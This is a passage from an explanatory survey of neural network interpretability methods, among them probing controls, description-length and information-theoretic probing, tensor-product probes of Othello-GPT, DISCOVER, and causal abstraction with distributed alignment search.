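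Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, a learned prompt for a frozen language model, scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests indicated the opposite. The reason may be that activations identify words, and a word's identity is enough to look up its random label. Accuracy on the control task therefore partly measures how clearly the activations identify words.

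The random labels also have to be chosen to test for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

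Description-length probing measures how much a probe has to learn before it does well. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. They begin with a small batch of labels, and both train the same probe on it. The sender then encodes the next batch using the probe's predictions, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Apart from the first batch, the total cost is

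L = −log₂ p(batch 2 | probe trained on batch 1) − log₂ p(batch 3 | probe trained on batches 1 and 2) − …

Suppose two probes are trained on 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and both end up giving the right label a probability of 99%. Sending a label takes one bit while the probe is guessing and about 0.0145 bits afterwards. If the first probe needs 100 examples to learn the task and the second needs 5,000, their full messages are about 240 and 5,070 bits long. The probes end up equally accurate, but the labels were available to the first in a form that was much easier to learn. When Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's task, random labels needed much longer codes than real parts of speech. Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size or random starting point.

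The most direct remedy for memorisation is to test the probe on words or sentence templates absent from its training data. No probe can predict a random label for a new word, so success on this test has to come from something more general. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell did this for trees in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). They trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical sentences full of invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Every probe did worse on these sentences, one of them by an average of 15 points, although most still beat the baselines. The scores on ordinary text therefore depended partly on word meanings. But the invented words were also new to the language models, which may explain some of the drop.

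### Is the information there at all?

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea behind many of these controls in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If probing is supposed to measure how much information activations R contain about a linguistic property T, they argued, the right quantity is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so every probe underestimates the information, and the best-performing probe comes closest. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, even if it is complex or "learns the task".

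A network computes its activations R from the sentence S, so they cannot contain more information about the syntax tree T than the sentence does, i.e. I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, the two sides are equal. BERT's activations would then contain exactly as much information about the tree as the text itself, and so would those of an untrained network that kept every sentence distinct. By this argument, asking whether the activations contain syntax is pointless. Pimentel and colleagues suggested instead measuring how much the activations add to simpler representations, such as word vectors without context, and found that BERT added fairly little.

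Most replies accept this mathematics but deny that mutual information is what researchers want to know. An encrypted letter may contain all the information in the original, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Yilun Xu and colleagues made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), by defining information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

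I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Each H_V is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve, without the activations in the first term and with them in the second. Unlike mutual information, the difference between the two terms can grow as a network processes a sentence, just as decrypting a letter makes it more useful. A trained layer can therefore contain more usable information about syntax than the raw text. Hewitt and colleagues later combined this definition with the baseline comparison in *Conditional Probing* (2021).

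The replies keep probing from being trivial, but the answer now depends on the choice of V, which researchers have to justify. The choice matters in practice. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that had equally few parameters. The parser scored 11 points higher at recovering links in English, but the structural probe did better on a second measure. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) improved on the original in all six languages it tested, which suggests that the models encode some syntax in a form that a single matrix B cannot capture. A good reason to prefer simple probes is that a later layer could use what they find. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which explains the method, Hewitt cautions that a probe shows only that a model encodes something in a way the probe can extract.

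### Decodable but unused

Even a selective probe with a short code may find information that the model does not use. Hernandez and colleagues found an example when they tried to mislead GPT-J. Each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then let the model complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the true answer was the model's first choice only 2% of the time, yet the map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, still decoded the true answer 54% of the time.

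Removing the information is a more direct test. Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

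One of the properties was whether a word begins a phrase. A linear probe could detect this with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94% of the time, both before and after the researchers removed the phrase information. Removing information about parts of speech lowered its accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the properties they tested, a high probe score did not reliably indicate that BERT needed the information.

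The two results are not equally conclusive. Directions that encode parts of speech may also carry other information about a word, so the fall to 62% could exaggerate how much BERT relies on parts of speech. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have used phrase boundaries encoded in some other way.

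## Probes that separate roles from fillers

If a network encodes a board using the tensor product formula, its representations of "my piece is on D4" and "my piece is on E4" contain the same vector for "my piece", combined with a different vector for each square. Separate linear probes for the two facts don't test this, because both can be accurate even if their directions have nothing in common. Researchers have tested it by building the formula into a probe and by using the formula to reconstruct a network's activations.

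### A board learned from lists of moves

The probe was first tried on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. When a move traps a line of enemy pieces between two of the mover's own, the trapped pieces change colour. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", with no information about the board. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, and Li and colleagues could recover the board position from the model's activations with a non-linear probe.

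According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes did much worse until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". The new labels depend on who is about to move, so the same black piece is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes could then read the board from the end of the fourth of eight layers, and adding vectors to the activations changed which moves the network predicted as legal. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

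### A probe made of squares and colours

The linear probes for Othello-GPT consist of 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of 64 squares. Researchers train the directions for each square separately, so nothing connects "mine on D4" with "mine on E4". Wattenberg and Viégas, who had predicted that directions like these would turn out to be related, worked with Andrew Lee on a probe that connects them. The probe of Lee and colleagues learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each "colour" (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a linear map M, which turns the activation h into a binding matrix B:

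B = M(h)

score of colour c on square s = r_s · B f_c

The squares are the roles and the colours are the fillers. Multiplying B by a square's vector unbinds that square and leaves a short vector describing what is on it. The probe then compares this vector with the three colour vectors to score each colour. Training adjusts M and all the vectors together until the correct colour scores highest on each square.

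Suppose the colour vectors are (−1, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for mine and (1, −1) for yours. If unbinding D4 gives (1, 1), the scores are −1 for empty, 2 for mine and 0 for yours, so the answer is "mine". The first number shows whether the square is occupied, and the second shows whose piece is on it. The probe learned colour vectors with a similar arrangement, in which the main axis separated empty from occupied squares and the other axis separated the two players.

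The probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, and it recovered 99% of the squares correctly from the seventh layer. The linear probes were equally accurate but had 98,304 parameters, compared with 56,582 for this probe.

### When the formula constrains nothing

The new probe's advantage in parameter count is smaller than it looks. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square does not change the probabilities, so the linear probes need only two directions per square, one for whether the square is occupied and one for who occupies it. Written that way, they need only 65,536 parameters, and the new probe's reduction in parameters falls from 42% to 14%.

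For the same reason, a probe with 64 numbers per square and two per colour does not test for shared structure. It can use the vector (1, 0, 0, …) for the first square, (0, 1, 0, …) for the second, and so on. Each row of B then contains the two numbers for one square, and M can compute them independently of every other square, so any set of linear probes can be written in this form. Lee and colleagues point this out, and it explains why the directions they calculated from the full-size probe matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. A variant with separate vectors for rows, columns and colours has the same freedom when it uses eight numbers for each row and each column.

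The formula starts to constrain the probe when there are fewer dimensions than squares. With 52, the two directions for a square must be mixtures of shared vectors, in the same proportions:

direction for "occupied" = r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + … + r₅₂a₅₂

direction for "mine rather than yours" = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … + r₅₂b₅₂

The numbers r₁ to r₅₂ are the entries of that square's vector, and the vectors a and b are the same for every square. Directions calculated from a compressed probe with 56 numbers per square still closely resembled the separately trained ones.

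Lee and colleagues also tested whether the linear probes can be compressed as well without using roles and fillers, by approximating the 192 directions with only the k most important dimensions. At k = 80, which takes about as many parameters as the structured probe, accuracy was only 85%. Reaching 99% took k = 120 and about 50% more parameters. This favours the structured probe, but the comparison is not quite fair. The structured probe can use up to 104 dimensions (52 × 2), and the researchers trained it to be as accurate as possible in that form, whereas they compressed the linear probes only after training them.

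A further control shows that high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a model represents squares and colours separately. Lee and colleagues made artificial activations by giving each of the 192 combinations of square and colour its own random vector and adding the 64 vectors for each board position. A tensor product probe trained on these activations also reached 99% accuracy, even though they contain no shared vectors for squares or colours.

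The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, and most of the others shared a row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity. It explained 24% for the probe trained on artificial activations and 3% for one trained on boards with randomly coloured squares. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the positions that occur in real games, but Othello-GPT's activations add to it.

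We also need these baselines to interpret the geometry of the square vectors. If we stretch all the square vectors in one direction and adjust M to compensate, every score stays the same, but the similarities between squares change. The similarities therefore depend partly on which of many solutions with the same scores training reaches.

Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit positions. To turn a piece on D4 from "mine" to "yours", they calculated the change in the binding matrix,

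ΔB = r_D4 ⊗ (f_yours − f_mine)

and used an approximate inverse of M to convert it into a change in the activation. They added this change at every layer at the latest move. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the moves that the network then predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of wrongly included or omitted moves was close to zero, even when they edited several squares at once.

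These edits show that the network uses its information about the board. Edits along the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so the results do not show that the network stores the board as a tensor product. The researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, so the low error counts may depend on finding a good strength each time. They do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate places for squares and colours.

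### Rebuilding activations from symbols

A probe can succeed by using only a small part of an activation. With their method DISCOVER, McCoy and colleagues instead try to reproduce the entire activation from the symbols in the input.

The researcher first chooses a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every element of the input a role. A training procedure then finds filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix W and a vector b for which

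activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

with the smallest average squared error. Finally, the researcher puts the formula's output into the network in place of the real activation and lets the network continue. If it still produces the right answers, the formula has captured everything about the activation that the network needs for the task.

McCoy and colleagues first applied this to small recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of each network compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half writes out the reversed list from that vector. The vector must therefore encode both the letters and their order. They compared five role schemes on ten such networks, all of which reversed every test list correctly.

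| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Does the network still reverse lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | often fails |
| Right to left | third from the end | almost as well as with bidirectional roles |
| Bidirectional | second from the start and third from the end | at least 99.98% correct in every network |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | worse than with bidirectional roles |
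| Bag of words | present (the same for all letters) | usually fails |

Positions counted from the end matter most for reversal, probably because the last letter has to come out first. In networks that copied lists, counting from the start generally worked better. Bidirectional roles had average scores of 97% or higher in all 12 combinations of four kinds of network and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving letters).

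The failures matter because they show that the formula cannot fit just anything. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

(Q M Z) − (Q S) + (V S) = (V M Z)

because every letter that appears in the same position with opposite signs cancels out. A network has no obligation to satisfy equations like this. Nor does adding parameters guarantee success: the neighbour scheme had 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme only 21, yet the neighbour scheme did worse in every combination. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the bag of words became a reasonably good description.

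### From letters to language models

McCoy and colleagues studied the activations at full stops in seven language models, which, unlike these small networks, do not have to compress a sentence into one vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", they replaced the activation at the full stop with a vector computed from a formula with roles for subject, verb and object. A separate decoder they had trained still wrote out every sentence correctly. For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real activations. A scheme that used the previous noun as each noun's role did much worse, although it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

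On more complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's output than with the activations the formula imitated. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 71% of sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the formula's output, although it had been trained only on real activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations are a noisy version of a role-filler code. That is plausible, but the formula also receives the correct words and positions as input, so its output can clearly encode information that is only faint in the activations.

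The next experiments tested what a language model itself uses, through six tasks that GPT-OSS-20b performs without a separate decoder. The model had to solve arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Each program defined two functions and two lists, x and y, then applied one of the functions to one of the lists, so the model could answer only if it kept track of which value belonged to which name.

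This time, the researchers replaced the activations at every layer for all the tokens that varied between problems. The most successful scheme used roles specific to the task, such as "second letter of the list x" or "adjective describing the object". In this scheme, each token's activation also contains a record of all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" would contain "the", "spy" and "helped", and "spy" would have the role "subject noun, as recorded at the verb".

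With this scheme, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as with its own activations on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token encoded only itself did worse, which suggests that tokens contain information about earlier ones. The best-performing scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, but the neighbour scheme's failure on letters suggests that having more roles would not have been enough on its own.

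### Which roles does the network use?

A good fit does not show which roles the network uses, because a richer role scheme can mimic a simpler one. If a network encodes only positions counted from the left, a formula with bidirectional roles can still match it perfectly by giving the same vector to all roles with the same left-hand position. DISCOVER can therefore show that the formula includes everything the network needs, but not that the network encodes every distinction the formula makes. For example, the GPT-OSS experiments used the same roles at all layers, but different layers may each encode only some of them. To find the simplest adequate scheme, a researcher would have to keep removing distinctions until the fit got worse, which McCoy and colleagues did not do.

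They did compare word order with syntax at the full stop, where word order gave a much better fit. This may have been because their decoder wrote sentences from left to right, which would favour a code based on word order. To test this, they trained new decoders to write out syntax trees, but bidirectional roles still worked best. These decoders may have derived the syntax from the word order, as a person can when parsing a written sentence.

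The researcher also has to devise the roles. For arithmetic, McCoy and colleagues used roles that recorded the operators seen so far, because multiplication is done before addition. For Python, they used roles that recorded which function or list a token belonged to and its place there. Devising roles is manageable for a few sentence patterns and small programs, but it is much harder for ordinary text, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant roles. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a version of the method can learn roles by itself, though only for networks much smaller than today's language models. Computation is another obstacle, since the experiments on GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 GPU-hours.

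### Replacing one pair at a time

Replacing a whole activation tests whether the formula is good enough overall. To test its parts, McCoy and colleagues used a technique called constituent surgery, which subtracts one role-filler pair from a real activation and adds another:

(Q M Z) − (Z in third place) + (U in third place) = (Q M U)

The list vectors on either side of this equation belong to the network, while the two pairs in the middle come from the formula. If the network adds up such pairs, it should continue as though it had received the new list, and the small letter networks almost always did.

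The GPT-OSS edits described at the start of this account were of this kind. Some changed a filler and others a role. They succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across the 31 types, with 100 examples of each type.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program applies | 95% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
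| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The researchers fitted the formula only to reproduce activations, not to make these edits work, whereas distributed alignment search trains a subspace specifically to make swaps succeed. The remaining failures are harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues see them as a sign that the network's symbols are only approximate, but a slightly wrong choice of roles could also cause them.

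Most edits have to change the activations at several tokens. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers changed the activations at "spy" and every later token, because each of them contains a record of the spy according to the formula. When they changed only the word's own token, filler edits still worked almost as well, but role edits worked much less often. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while information about its role is spread over many. If an edit moves "polite" from the object to the subject only at its own token, the later tokens still encode it as describing the object, so the activations contradict one another.

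Perhaps the role edits only moved words to a different numbered position, without changing anything about grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place. But in one it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the other from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence would work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the other sentence's edit at most 7%. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", the matching edit worked at least 98% of the time, but the other sentence's edit worked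 up to 61% of the time. The roles in GPT-OSS therefore depend on sentence structure, but some grammatically different roles seem to overlap.

### Combinations the formula has never seen

All of this could still be true of a network that has a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as "C in third place" and "C in fourth place". DISCOVER can fit such a network if its role and filler vectors have enough dimensions to effectively memorise a vector for each pair. It would then be wrong to say that the network combines roles with fillers.

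McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some letter-position pairs when they fitted the formula. The fitting data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The network had been trained on all combinations, so this tests how regular its code is, not how well it handles new inputs. The formula can predict the missing pair if C has its own vector that the network combines with each position in the same way, but not if every pair has an unrelated vector.

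Even then, the network might get some answers right by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the formula has never seen A, C or D in those places. The vectors for the other three letters fix their positions, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill them, so a network that guesses is right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the chance is

1/n!

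which is about 4% for four pairs and less than 1% for five. This is a generous baseline, since it assumes that the network knows which letters are missing.

For lists of five words, all in positions new to the formula, the decoders reproduced 86 to 90% of lists in the three language models that the researchers used to set up the test. This required a penalty that discouraged the formula from using more dimensions than it needed. Without the penalty, the score was zero, so a formula can fit the familiar pairs very well without capturing the regularity behind them. The penalty did not create that regularity. When the researchers built artificial codes with an unrelated vector for each pair, the formula failed on new pairs.

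On further held-out pairs, all seven language models scored well above the baseline, except at the first layer in some cases. Five of the six GPT-OSS tasks and almost all the letter networks did too. The sixth GPT-OSS task, arithmetic, scored only 43% with two new pairs in the tests used to choose the penalty, below the 50% expected from guessing. The formula had fitted arithmetic almost as well as the other tasks when it had seen all the combinations, so a good fit on familiar pairs is not enough to show that a network combines roles and fillers systematically.

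### Linear probes without separate training

As mentioned earlier, Zhang and McCoy calculated linear probes from a tensor product formula, which they had fitted in the same way as DISCOVER. They first undo the final step of the formula, using an approximate inverse W⁺:

T ≈ W⁺(h − b)

Here h is the activation and T is the table of role-filler products. Unbinding one role, say the subject, gives an estimate of its filler, which they compare with the vector of every possible filler:

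score for "actor" as subject = f_actor · (T u_subject)

Because every step is linear, the steps combine into a single set of weights, which is an ordinary linear probe. Replacing u_subject with u_object turns it into a probe for the object. Neither probe needs separate training, although fitting the formula already required knowing the words and their roles.

For EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the calculated probe identified the subject 100% of the time and a trained one 99.8%. The gap was larger for ModernBERT, where the calculated probe scored 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%. The approximate inverse may partly explain this gap, because the table can have many more entries than the activation, and when it does, no matrix can recover every possible table exactly.

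The calculated probes also often failed where trained probes did. In a recurrent network that reversed lists of six numbers, a trained probe identified the first number 59% of the time, and the calculated probe 57%. The network reversed every test list correctly, so the information was present. When Zhang and McCoy replaced its activation with their formula, it still reversed 99.96% of lists. In another kind of recurrent network, the calculated probe identified the first number 76% of the time and the trained probe 66%, so training had not found the best linear probe.

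## Testing a hypothesized algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers can edit a network's activations without a formula for how it encodes information, by copying in activations from another run of the same network. If they have a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows, they can also predict what it should output after the swap. In causal abstraction, researchers use such predictions to test whether the network follows that algorithm, which is a more specific question than they can answer with other ways of editing activations.

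### What each kind of edit can show

Ablation removes part of a network's activity, for example by setting it to zero. A drop in performance suggests that the network needed that part. Amnesic probing, which removed part-of-speech information from BERT, was a form of ablation. But a drop doesn't show what the missing part contributed. Performance may also drop because later layers now receive vectors unlike any in training.

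Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. It can show that a direction changes the output in a particular way, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but not that the network normally uses this direction to produce that output.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another to test whether that location carries information that differs between the two inputs. Causal tracing is a well-known version. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) illustrates it with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers disrupt the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, restore one activation from the normal run, and measure how much of the original probability of "Seattle" returns.

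Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used probes, ablation and patching on the same small transformers. They trained these networks to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. The obvious method is to calculate

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At the token for D, linear probes recovered both Bᴰ and N / Bᴰ almost perfectly, as if the network were working through the formula there. (Much of this was already decodable before training.) When Darade and Thorat stopped the output tokens from reading the token for D, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 32%. The network therefore needed this connection, but the ablation did not reveal which quantity passed through it.

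The researchers used patching to test what the output tokens read from the token for D. They replaced this information with what the output tokens would have read on another input. If the other input differed only in N, or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed only in D, the network gave the other input's answer 99.8% of the time. A connection that carried N / Bᴰ would have been sensitive to all three numbers, so the connection seems to carry only the digit's position.

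An interchange intervention is an activation patch whose result is predicted by a hypothesized algorithm. It can test whether a component behaves as a specific variable, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", rather than just whether it carries relevant information. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) traces such swaps to research on when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a complex one and research on how an input's effect passes through a network's parts.

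### Swapping the same variable in an algorithm and a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose we think it adds the first two and then the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

We first write this algorithm as a causal graph, with arrows from a and b to S, and from S and c to the output. We then choose a location L in the network that might encode S, such as a group of neurons in one layer.

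The test needs two inputs, a base whose computation we edit and a source that supplies the new value. Let the base be 1 + 2 + 3 and the source 4 + 5 + 6. In the algorithm, we run the base but set S to its value on the source, which is 9 instead of 3. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, we run the source and record the activation at L, then run the base with that activation in place of its own at L. If the network then outputs 12, its output matches the algorithm's, even though neither input alone gives 12.

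The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this works for every base and source, and for every variable in the algorithm:

network(base, with L from the source) = algorithm(base, with S from the source)

The network itself can be far more complicated than the algorithm, with connections between all its neurons. Real networks rarely match on every pair, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

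IIA = number of swaps where the two outputs match ÷ number of swaps tested

The meaning of a high score depends on the pairs tested. Suppose a rival algorithm first computes T = b + c and then a + T. For the same base and source, swapping T gives 1 + 11 = 12, which the original algorithm also predicts, so this pair can't distinguish the two. Changing the source to 4 + 5 + 9 does distinguish them, because swapping S still gives 12, while swapping T gives 1 + 14 = 15.

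| What the swapped location holds | Output with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Output with source 4 + 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The two algorithms agree whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in only 6.7% of pairs, so random sampling would soon distinguish them. Random sampling works less well for yes-or-no tasks. If the correct answer stays the same after half of the swaps, an edit that does nothing has an IIA of 50%.

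*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the addition test to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which had learned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the paper compared algorithms that add different pairs of numbers first. It used the task to show that a hypothesized algorithm can be only partly faithful to the network.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on two networks they trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several words such as "every", "no" and "not". Their hypothesized algorithm computes how each phrase in one sentence relates to the matching phrase in the other, then combines these relations up a tree. Swapping activations showed that the network based on BERT, which got 88% of new examples right, partly matched this algorithm. The other, an older recurrent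 network, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

### Why single neurons are not enough

These early tests assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two neurons, which rotate the inputs by 20°:

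h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. If the base input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and the source input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, swapping in the source's value for x₁ changes the algorithm's output from false to true. But replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". We might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent x₁ separately.

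It does, but along the direction r = (0.94, 0.34) instead of along either neuron. We can swap only the part of the activation that lies in this direction:

new activation = base + r × (r · (source − base))

The result is (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training a rotation, also called the alignment map. It rotates the activation, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates back. The network then finishes its run, and training adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

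Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. "A, A, B, B" and "A, B, C, D" are therefore true, while "A, B, C, C" is false. The natural algorithm has two variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for these variables with an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by a systematic search. In the third layer, the same hypothesis scored only about 50%, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons. A rival algorithm, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, scored about 50% in all layers.

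The researchers trained and scored the rotations for this task on the same pairs. The scores therefore show that a suitable rotation exists for those pairs, but not that it works on others.

Even after a perfect score, we may not know which variable the location stores. In the addition example, a location that stores a and b side by side would pass every test for a + b, because replacing 1 and 2 with 4 and 5 has the same effect on the total as replacing their sum, 3, with 9. To tell the two cases apart, we have to try swapping only part of the location. If we can replace the 1 with 4 and keep the 2, the network should output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which would be impossible if the location stored only the sum.

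Geiger and colleagues did this by training another rotation inside the subspace they had found. The equality variables did not split into representations of individual objects, but the result was different for a BERT model that judged sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". In that model, DAS had found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", with an IIA of 100%. Swapping one word's identity inside this subspace worked up to 98% of the time. The subspace stored the two words side by side, so BERT had probably not yet computed how they were related.

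### Searching larger models

Standard DAS requires researchers to choose how many coordinates to swap. Ideally, they would repeat the search for each possible number, which means 1,024 searches for a vector with 1,024 entries. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (use the source's), and training gradually pushes each weight toward 0 or 1.

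They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to output "Yes" if the amount was within the range and "No" otherwise. It was correct 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
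| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms, which are compatible with each other, score better. Suppose the range is $1.30 to $8.55, the base amount is $0.50 and the source amount is $9.50. The answer for both amounts is "No". But if we copy "above the lower limit" from the source into the base, the base amount counts as above the lower limit and below the upper one, so the answer should become "Yes". Copying the source's answer would instead give "No".

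Wu and colleagues then tested the rotations in new settings without retraining them. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Other rotations scored 83% when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and 83% when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These tests matter because a full rotation of Alpaca's activations has 16.8 million trainable numbers, so it could easily fit coincidences in the training pairs. On prompts that Alpaca originally got wrong, swaps still produced the predicted answer 71% of the time, so Alpaca may have been using the same method and narrowly missing the answer.

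A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the network may store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or it may follow an algorithm nobody has thought to test.

Choosing the subspace size by hand is still common, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. Some researchers reduce the search by training only the directions they swap. For one direction in a model the size of Alpaca, this means training 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

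Researchers also have to choose which token to edit. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated this step with a second transformer that finds the tokens where a model represents a concept and constructs the directions to swap. It achieved the best results at the time on RAVEL, a set of tests that measure how well a method separates a model's knowledge of different attributes. But a more powerful search tool could add information to the model instead of finding what is already there, and Sun and colleagues designed HyperDAS partly to limit this risk.

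IIA counts only whether the final answer matches, so it misses partial effects. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 90% and "are" 10%, and a swap that should change the verb to "are" moves these to 60% and 40%. IIA counts this as a failure, although the odds in favour of "is" have fallen from 9 to 1.5. A graded score can record the change as

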